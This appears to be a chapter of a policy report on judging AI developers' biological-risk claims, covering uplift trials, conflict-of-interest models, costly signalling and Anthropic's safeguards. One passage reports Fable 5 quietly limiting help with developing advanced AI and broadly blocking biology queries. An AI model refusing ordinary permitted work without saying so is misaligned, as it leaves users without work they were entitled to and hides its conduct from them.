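After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded in a repeat of the study. Few people who warn the public about AI have said so precisely what would change their minds.

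Anthropic had said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had crossed the company's threshold. The trial makes that less likely than Anthropic's experiments with written plans had suggested. It doesn't show that the statement was false, because Anthropic didn't claim that the model had crossed the threshold.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that it directly tested only one scenario, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. He adds that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way, so even a well-run trial may finish too late to settle an argument about the newest model.

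The trial used only models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a planning step that took no manual skill. The researchers found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

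If bad advice stopped many of these novices, better advice should help the next group. But Rodriguez and colleagues reached this explanation after they knew the result, and they say only that future studies "could" find greater uplift, which no repeat of the trial can refute. A repeat could test the median forecast from Parry and colleagues' panel, which is that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If bad advice was the main obstacle, those figures are probably too low.

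### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They compared people using mid-2025 AI models with people who had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

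On one long virology task, novices with AI did no better than those without it, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. Everyone doing the task was given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for information, where AI would have helped most. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the rest.

Both groups were overconfident. Participants who said they were 100% sure scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it. In the laboratory trial, people using AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. These results are a reason for caution about the Mythos 5 weapons scenario, where the published evidence of uplift is what participants said about it.

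The table shows how the three results affect claims from earlier in the debate.

| Claim | Virology test milestone | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models can answer expert-level virology questions | Supports | Leaves untouched | Supports |
| AI gives novices no more help than a search engine | Leaves untouched | Supports weakly, for laboratory work | Weakens strongly, for work on a computer |
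| Mid-2025 models greatly help novices in a laboratory | Leaves untouched | Weakens | Leaves untouched |
| Mythos 5 can help well-resourced attackers | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
| Terrorists want biological weapons | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |

The computer study also compares people using AI with people using an ordinary internet search, as the blogger who criticized biosecurity research in 2023 had asked. The warnings have held up well on that point, at least for written work. The study weakens any claim that safeguards in mid-2025 reliably blocked this sort of help, since about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. However, the participants were answering test questions, and the safeguards might have been more likely to block a request for a weapons plan.

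### Sealing a prediction and opening it later

An expert whose evidence must stay secret can still build a track record. She writes down a prediction with a probability and a date, and adds a long string of random characters. She then runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing even a comma changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the text. She publishes the code somewhere that records the date. When the outcome is known, she releases the file, and anyone can run it through the same function to check that the codes match.

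The random characters stop people from guessing the prediction. Without them, an outsider could calculate the code for "yes", "no" and every whole percentage, and see which one matched.

Hong and colleagues took some similar precautions. They registered the trial with a service that records dates before participants started work, and registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They also specified in advance which outputs of a public random-number service they would use to assign participants, so nobody could choose a split that favored a particular result.

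A matching code proves that the prediction existed on the date in question and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the claimant had good evidence, since she may have guessed, or that she made only one prediction. Someone who wants a perfect record on ten yes-or-no questions can seal 1,024 files, one for every possible set of answers, and open only the correct one. Claimants should therefore publish a numbered list of everything they have sealed and set the opening dates in advance. Outsiders should count any file that stays closed as a wrong prediction.

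That rule would be unfair if opening a file could put people in danger, so the predictions should be about results, not methods. For example, a company could seal a prediction that at least 15% of novices using its newest model will complete the core tasks in a repeat of the 2025 trial. This prediction reveals nothing about how to make a weapon. An outside laboratory should run the repeat, since a company that tests its own model can keep adjusting the test until the prediction comes true.

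A legislator who has to vote this month can't use a sealed prediction because she can't read it yet, but her successors can use it to judge the same company's later warnings. It is especially useful if public forecasters without access to the secret evidence answer the same questions. If the company has a Brier score of 0.10 and the public forecasters have 0.11, the secret evidence added very little on those questions. If the public forecasters score 0.25 instead, outsiders have a good reason to take the company's next warning on that subject more seriously.

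## How a conflict of interest should change the weight

People have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from being believed, whether or not their claim is true. Most people who warn about AI and biological weapons have such a conflict, as do most people who dismiss the warnings. Examples include companies that sell AI models and investors in their rivals.

### Stake, bias and error

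A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a stake in prescribing its drug. She is biased if the shares make her prescribe it more often than she otherwise would, and she is wrong if the drug doesn't help her patient. The shares might not change what she prescribes, and even if they do bias her, she might still be right because the drug happens to be the best one available.

Outsiders can often find an expert's stake in public records, but bias is much harder to see, even for the person who has it. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that conflicted experts more often settle sincerely on the profitable answer when they are unsure than give it knowing it is wrong, though people assume the reverse. An AI company's staff could therefore believe their own warning or reassurance and still be biased.

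### A model of a claimant who may be biased

A simple model shows how much a conflict of interest should matter. Suppose the claimant benefits from warning. With probability *b*, the claimant warns whether or not the danger is real. Otherwise the claimant reports honestly but imperfectly, warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't.

*likelihood ratio of a warning = [b + (1 − b) × 0.9] ÷ [b + (1 − b) × 0.1]*

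The table applies this to an outsider who starts at 10%. All the numbers are invented.

| *b* | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.28 | about 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | about 1.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Even a small chance of bias makes a warning much weaker evidence. At *b* = 0.2 the claimant is probably honest, but the warning's likelihood ratio falls by almost two-thirds because false alarms become nearly three times as common.

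However, the ratio never falls below 1. If a claimant would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way. People who argue "they make money from this, so it's false" should return to the probability they assigned before hearing the warning, here 10%, but go no lower.

Real bias is usually partial. A researcher may become a little too willing to see danger in an ambiguous result. If that raises her false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and she still catches 90% of real dangers, her ratio falls to 3, about the same as at *b* = 0.2.

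### Statements against interest

Now suppose the same claimant, who profits from warnings, says there is no danger. In the model a biased claimant never says this, so this one must be honest. An honest claimant gives a reassurance with probability 0.9 if there is no danger and 0.1 if there is, so the reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of safety. That holds for any *b* below 1, because the factor (1 − *b*) multiplies both probabilities and cancels out. More bias therefore makes reassurances rarer without making them weaker evidence. An outsider who gave the danger a 10% chance should lower that to about 1%.

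American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude hearsay, but they may admit it when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

The SecureBio employee who debated the blogger in 2023 agreed that none of the papers showed that the models of the time made biological risk worse. SecureBio works on biological risk, so it benefits if people think AI increases that risk. The employee's concession therefore deserves more weight than the same words from a company that sells models.

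The ratio of 9 holds only if biased claimants never speak against their interests, but one might concede something small to win trust for a bigger claim. If half of claimants are biased, and the biased half give a reassurance 10% of the time regardless of the truth, the ratio falls from 9 to 5.

The adjustment also depends on knowing whether the claimant would profit from alarm or from reassurance. Suppose *b* is 0.5, but the outsider thinks a biased claimant is equally likely to profit from either. Then a warning and a reassurance each have a ratio of about 2.3, and neither counts as a statement against interest.

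Outsiders can learn something about *b* without finding out whether the dangers were real. If about half of the possible dangers in some field are real, an honest claimant should make the profitable claim about half the time. Someone who has made it ten times out of ten is either biased or has hit a coincidence with odds of about 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows what share of AI dangers are real, so this test works best for claimants whose statements change whenever their interests do.

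### What AI developers gain and lose from warnings

A developer that warns about its own technology may get attention, a hearing from governments, and rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Saying that a model could help build a weapon also implies that the model is very good at biology, which may appeal to drug companies. But the developer may have to delay a release or block paying customers, and its warning could be used against it in court if someone later misuses the model.

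The direction of a company's bias can change from one claim to the next. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the CB-2 threshold, it would have had to meet its own stricter requirements, so it had an interest in finding that the model had not crossed it. Its general warnings about the industry don't trigger those requirements. Outsiders should therefore work out who gains from each claim rather than assign one level of bias to the whole company.

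On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it covers. Sacks also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

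A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He points out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers. He adds that the company gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control.

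The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, since the law's duties don't apply to most of them. It's a weaker answer for large rivals. SB 53 makes the biggest developers publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic had already published its own, so the law probably burdened it less than it burdened a competitor that hadn't.

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the czar's post, when the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei replied to Baker that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that a federal regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Big chains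 probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco has those rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. So a rule can be worth having even if it gives large companies some advantage.

Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests in Silicon Valley, and asks whether that makes his accusation hypocritical. Under the model, those interests make his accusation weaker evidence but don't make it false.

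If he is entirely right about Anthropic's motives, outsiders should use a high *b* for the company's unsupported statements about danger. They would still have no reason to change their minds about the laboratory trial with 153 novices, because a different organization ran it.

### The planned share sale

The sums at stake grew in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to sell shares to the public. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and that the company expected to list before Thanksgiving. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each of the seven founders planned to sell shares worth about $250 million, although they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings eventually.

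The sale strengthens the company's interests but doesn't make it easier to tell whether they favor overstating or understating the risk. News that a model can help with advanced biology might please investors who want to own the most capable AI, but it might also lead investors who worry about lawsuits to sell.

The prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, devotes 93 pages to 88 risk factors. American law can make a company pay investors if it leaves out a serious risk, so a company selling shares has good reason to list everything it can think of. Most of these disclosures are therefore not statements against interest, and a reader learns little from the length of the list. Specific numbers are more informative. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a figure that no company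 would use to promote itself.

Developers also support some rules that require little of them. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US government to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Because the suppliers would do most of the work, signing the letter doesn't show much about how worried the signatories are. But it doesn't fit the theory of regulatory capture either, because screening DNA orders wouldn't hold back a rival AI company.

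### Everyone else's interests

It would be unfair to apply the discount only to companies that warn. This table sets out the likely interests of four other groups.

| Group | What it may gain if people believe the warnings | What it may lose | What it could say against its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity organizations | Grants and influence on policy | Credibility, if the danger never appears | Current models add little risk |
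| Virologists | Money for vaccines and other defenses | Freedom to do experiments that new rules might restrict | Our own experiments need tighter rules |
| Developers of open models | Perhaps contracts for defensive work | Permission to publish their models' weights | Our newest model is too dangerous to release |
| Security agencies | Budgets, powers and protection from blame after an attack | Trust, if they raise too many false alarms | We overestimated this threat |

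If several biosecurity organizations depend on one funder that takes catastrophic risks seriously, each has a reason to avoid results that would disappoint that funder. The funder needn't give any instructions to create this pressure, because it naturally hires and supports people who already agree with it. Separately, the organizations may all share the funder's mistakes.

Virologists know more than almost anyone about how hard the laboratory work is, so their reassurances deserve attention. But some of them do research that governments might restrict if the public became more frightened of engineered viruses. If one of these researchers said that AI made her field's published methods too easy to follow, she would be speaking against her own interest.

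Open-model developers have the most to lose from warnings about misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. In the probability model, if *b* is 0.5 for a claimant who profits from reassurance, "there is no danger" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. An outsider who started with a 10% probability of danger should lower it to 6%, whereas the same statement from an unbiased source would lower it to about 1%.

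Security agencies usually get more blame for missing an attack than for warning of one that never happens. Britain may well need MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre, but an agency that asks for a new role has an interest in showing that the role is needed.

A researcher's career can create ties that a list of funders won't show. Hindustan Times reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study of novices solving biology problems on a computer, worked at Scale AI during the study and joined OpenAI in June 2026. The move came months after the paper, and nothing suggests that it affected the results, but it illustrates how few people with the relevant skills will spend their whole careers outside the industry.

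### How much sponsorship changes medical research

Medicine has the best measurements of how a conflict of interest affects published findings. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

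| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |

If half of the independent studies of a product were favorable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method and better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, the analysis and the "spin" in the write-up. A reader who checked only whether the trial followed the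 rules could miss most of these.

A ratio of 1.27 could mean that a favorable result is much weaker evidence when the study is sponsored. Suppose half of all products work, and honest studies favor a product with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Sponsored studies are then 1.27 times as likely to be favorable if *b* is 0.27, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a favorable result from 9 to about 2.7. But the ratio could also be 1.27 without any bias if the companies had chosen better products to test, so that 67% of theirs worked compared with 50% of everyone else's. Lundh and colleagues believe there is a real industry bias, but we can't tell from their ratio how much of the gap it explains.

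The size of the effect also varies widely by field. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of four reviews sponsored by the artificial sweetener industry had favorable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry funding, a ratio of about 17. With so few reviews, though, the interval runs from 2 to 127. In surgery, five studies had found an association between sponsorship and positive results and six had not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*.

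*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, reported larger benefits than industry-funded ones, the opposite of what a conflict of interest would suggest. One plausible reason is that a company loses a lot of money if it takes a useless drug into human trials, so it wants accurate results at the animal stage. An AI developer may have a similar reason to test its own filters honestly before a release, whatever it later says about them in public.

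### Why these figures can't simply be moved to AI

The 1.27 figure from drug studies should not be used to adjust an AI company's claims in either direction. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good, so researchers can agree on what counts as a favorable result. What counts as favorable is less clear for an AI developer, because a high score on a virology test might help sales but delay the release.

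The medical comparison also depends on having many independent studies. Most reports of drug trials declare their funding, and trials in the same area are often similar enough for researchers to combine them. Few outsiders can test a leading AI model with its safeguards removed, so there is no large group of independent results to compare with the developers' own. The tests also differ from one company to the next, which makes their results harder to combine.

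The drug figures also come from published studies, and nobody has measured how much a sponsor's influence changes when the study is secret.

Two lessons seem likely to carry over to AI. First, a well-designed study can still have a slanted conclusion, so readers should compare a system card's summary with the results in its chapters. Second, outside laboratories could in principle repeat the developers' biological tests on the same models, which would show how often the developers' results were more convenient for the developers than the outside results were.

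### Why admitting a conflict may not help

Many professions deal with conflicts of interest by making experts disclose them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in an experiment that disclosure can leave the audience worse off. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers asked 147 students to play one of two roles. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed the value of the coins, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this.

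| Average across the jars (true average $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing their conflict of interest made the advisers exaggerate more. Cain suggests that they expected estimators to discount the advice, so they raised it to compensate, and that they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The estimators put somewhat less weight on the advice, but their errors still grew.

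Cain acknowledges a weakness in this experiment. People tended to underestimate the jars' contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

A second experiment, with 261 people and local house prices, mostly avoided the problem. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice itself rose by about $19,000. The estimators' average earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

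Warnings about bias may fail even when they are blunt. In another study that Cain describes, 112 students saw a figure for the population of the United States that was 50% too high or too low, and similar figures for other questions. Some learned that the person who supplied the figures wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers still shifted toward the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

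Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when audiences got feedback and could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker reply that the advisers' lies in those experiments were unrealistically easy to detect. Cain's reputation is tied to the original finding, but the reply is reasonable. It applies especially well to secret evidence, because outsiders rarely learn whether the advice was good.

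A company doesn't make a warning more reliable by admitting its commercial interests at the start. Cain thinks disclosure should help people who already know how much to discount such a warning, such as professional investors. Other readers can protect themselves a little by writing down their own estimate before looking at the company's.

When an expert has a conflict of interest, outsiders will probably benefit from a second opinion. In experiments by Robertson (2011), access to an unbiased adviser was the strongest influence on how well laypeople did, although they were poor judges of when they needed one. Robertson recommends second opinions and "blinding" experts. Here, blinding would mean that reviewers grade test results without knowing which company's model produced them.

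### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI models, have committed up to £200 million between them. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* carries what appears to be the official text of the announcement.

The companies seem to be contributing in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they get the lab's scientists used to the donor's products. They could also give a donor more influence than the same amount of cash would, because a lab that has built its research around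 two companies' models can't easily replace them after a disagreement.

The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. The AI Security Institute is better suited to checking AI companies' claims. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But if a minister wants to know whether a company's biological warning is sound, the lab's staff will be among the obvious people to ask.

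The lab exists because people believe AI changes biological risk, so it benefits from warnings about the danger in general. It also depends on two donors, both AI developers, so it benefits from good relations with them and might hesitate to say that their safeguards had failed. Outsiders should be most careful with a statement that serves both interests, such as the claim that AI makes biology more dangerous and the donors' models are the best defense.

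The government isn't neutral either. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" in AI while it lags behind the United States and China in building the best models. Britain needs the companies' cooperation to play that role. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI.

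The plans include some protection against conflicts of interest. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government's £100 million gives it funding that the companies don't control. The announcement didn't name the committee's members.

The lab's contracts with its donors are better evidence of its independence than the word "independent". Outsiders should check whether a donor can withdraw its credits early, whether it can review or delay a publication, and whether the lab may use its access to test the donor's safeguards. A fixed commitment with no right of veto would make a low *b* plausible. If the lab then reported that an OpenAI or Anthropic safeguard had failed, outsiders could give the finding nearly its full weight, because neither donor would have wanted it. If the lab published only good news about its donors' models for several years,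 outsiders should give its next reassurance much less weight.

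## What costly actions show about a claimant's beliefs

A company can announce in a blog post that its new AI model might help terrorists. The post costs little, and it costs the same whether the claim is true or false. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

Cheap talk can still inform a listener. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed speaker can tell a listener who knows that their interests differ. Suppose the true size of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a company always wants outsiders to think it is 10 points higher than it is. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are invented.) Outsiders can't trust an exact figure, because the company would add 10 to it. But they can trust the company to choose honestly between "below 30" and "above 30". They then take the middle of the stated range as their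 estimate, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". If the true figure is 20, the company wants them to believe 30, so it truthfully says "below 30" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

If the company wanted outsiders' estimates to be 25 or more points too high, outsiders could learn nothing from its statements. A conflict of interest can therefore make honest warnings vague even when the details would be safe to publish.

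### When an action separates believers from pretenders

Actions can convey more than words. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence illustrated this with education. Employers can't see directly which applicants are capable. If capable people find a degree easier to get, it may be just difficult enough that the higher pay for graduates justifies the effort only for them. Employers can then use the degree to identify capable workers, even if the course taught them nothing useful.

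A costly signal is an action that is worth taking only for someone who believes what it implies. Safeguards are such a signal if they are worthwhile only for a company that believes its own warning.

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either kind of company. The believer also expects the safeguards to prevent future losses of 6, such as lawsuits after an attack. The pretender expects no such losses.

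| Cost of the safeguards | Believer's gain | Pretender's gain | What outsiders learn from seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Nothing, because both companies would install them |
| 12 | 10 + 6 − 12 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | The company believes its warning |

Safeguards that cost between 10 and 16 separate the two companies, because only the believer will pay for them. Above 16, neither company will. The range also changes with the rewards. If being believed becomes worth 13, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, a pretender gains 1 by paying 12 for safeguards, so paying for them is no longer evidence of belief.

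A company that believes its own warnings can't always prevent the losses it fears. Anthropic tells prospective investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a careless rival would cause the disaster anyway, the believer's gain of 6 disappears, and it loses 2 on the safeguards, as the pretender does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a similar problem where even well-intentioned companies can't afford better practices. A company that turns down a costly safeguard may therefore still believe its warnings.

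Safeguards that nobody is supposed to notice can be informative even if they cost much less. Neither company gets the 10 for being believed when nobody is watching, so at a cost of 5, the believer still gains 1 while the pretender loses 5. An auditor who discovers that a company has been quietly paying for filters has good evidence that it takes the danger seriously, unless the filters serve some other purpose.

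### Four ways to pay

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report uses four types of cost, which the political scientist Kai Quek derived by asking whether the claimant bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the claimant does next.

| Type | When the claimant pays | Example for an AI company |
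|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does next | Building a facility for testing models |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can earn some of the money back by following through | Research that makes models easier to interpret |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Filters that use computing power on every request |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test each model before release |

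Anthropic delayed releasing Claude until another developer had put out a similarly capable product, and the report treated this early decision as an installment cost.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested how people react to each type of costly signal. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The threat had cost the country, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to 10. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for every type of signal. A cost of 2 did so only if the country could recover the money by carrying out the threat. Small sacrifices seem to impress people very little, though they may react differently to companies.

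Quek also notes that some installment costs are uncertain because the sender may stop incurring them. This applies to AI safeguards because a company can usually loosen a filter at any time.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the filters add a "moderate" computing cost and would block some legitimate requests. Users could see those refusals, but only Anthropic knew how much the extra computing cost. The company let vetted organizations apply for exemptions, so it could keep some of the biology customers the filters might have driven away.

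The security controls are weak evidence of what Anthropic believed about biological weapons. A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Anthropic would have wanted to protect them from theft even if it thought the model was harmless. The filters are better evidence because they initially covered only biological weapons. But an outsider can't tell from "moderate" whether the filters were closer to the 8 or the 12 in the example.

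Anthropic's policy also required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, as it explained at the time. Releasing Opus 4 without them would have broken a published promise. The company's main commitment was therefore the policy itself, and activating the protections showed that it kept its word when doing so was burdensome.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, and added monitoring and stricter refusals. Again, users could see the refusals but not what the monitoring cost. The step also benefited OpenAI commercially, because it could sell the product immediately without breaking its own rules. And OpenAI acted two months after Anthropic, when doing nothing would have made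 it look careless by comparison. That makes the step somewhat weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed.

### Blocking biology questions

Anthropic's costliest visible safeguard came with Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answered them instead. The block affected students with ordinary questions as well as drug researchers, who might have paid a lot for the better model.

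Anyone with an account could see this drawback, because the apps display a notice when they switch models. Outside testers also ran into it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that most evaluators connected their own software to Fable 5, and that a flagged question sent this way got no answer unless the evaluator had set up a fallback.

Customers bear some of the cost of Anthropic's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model answers, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It says the charge helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Costs that customers bear are a sacrifice for Anthropic only if they make some customers leave.

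Anthropic says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months, so the broad block was a cheap way to start selling the model to programmers sooner. But a narrow filter like the one on Opus 4 would have been even cheaper, and a company that privately thought the danger was trivial could have used one. The broad block is therefore moderately good evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

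In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and reported that biology-related switches had fallen by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people with everyday health and education questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Drug companies are probably worth more to Anthropic than students are, so it seems to have kept the blocks that cost it the most per customer. A company that was only pretending to believe in the danger would have been keen to remove those blocks.

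Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced AI, at first without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. Refusing to help people build rival models has an obvious business purpose, which weakens the limits as evidence of sincere concern. They would otherwise be good evidence, because Anthropic evidently hadn't expected public credit for them.

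### Restricting access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an earlier model called Mythos and let only invited organizations use it. The access program was for defending computer systems, so the restriction was weak evidence of what Anthropic thought about biology.

Outsiders disagreed about what the restriction cost. Fortune (2026) suggested that such a stance could pay off in the long run for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that skeptics wondered whether Anthropic simply couldn't handle the extra demand. The company said its only motive was safety. If it was short of computing power, it gave up few sales by limiting access, because it couldn't have served many more customers. The public knew that Mythos wasn't for sale but couldn't see how much spare capacity Anthropic had.

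When Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available in June, one of its managers told Fortune (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its safeguards. Mythos 5, the same model without the extra filters, remained restricted. Most customers could use Fable 5 instead, so restricting Mythos 5 mainly cost Anthropic sales in the blocked subjects. Anthropic lost those same sales by blocking Fable 5's answers, so outsiders shouldn't count the two restrictions as separate sacrifices.

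### Whether the safeguards are advertising

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over the limited release of Mythos, according to Axios. The accusation is plausible, since a warning about a model also advertises its abilities.

A safeguard costs a company less overall if it also works as advertising. In the example, if safeguards that cost 12 also bring in new business worth 3, their net cost is 9. The pretender then gains 1 by installing them, so installing them no longer shows what the company believes. Outsiders should subtract any such benefit before deciding whether an action was costly.

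This objection applies better to the Mythos release than to the biology blocks, because the blocks turned away the customers most likely to pay for a model's skill in biology. If safeguards paid for themselves as advertising, other developers would also be eager to show how carefully they handle biology, but when Ho and Berg looked in 2025, several hadn't said whether they tested for biological risk.

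The timing of later changes also counts against the objection. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of its original Mythos and Fable safeguards in September, shortly before it filed to sell shares. A company that thought its restrictions attracted investors would probably have kept them until after the sale.

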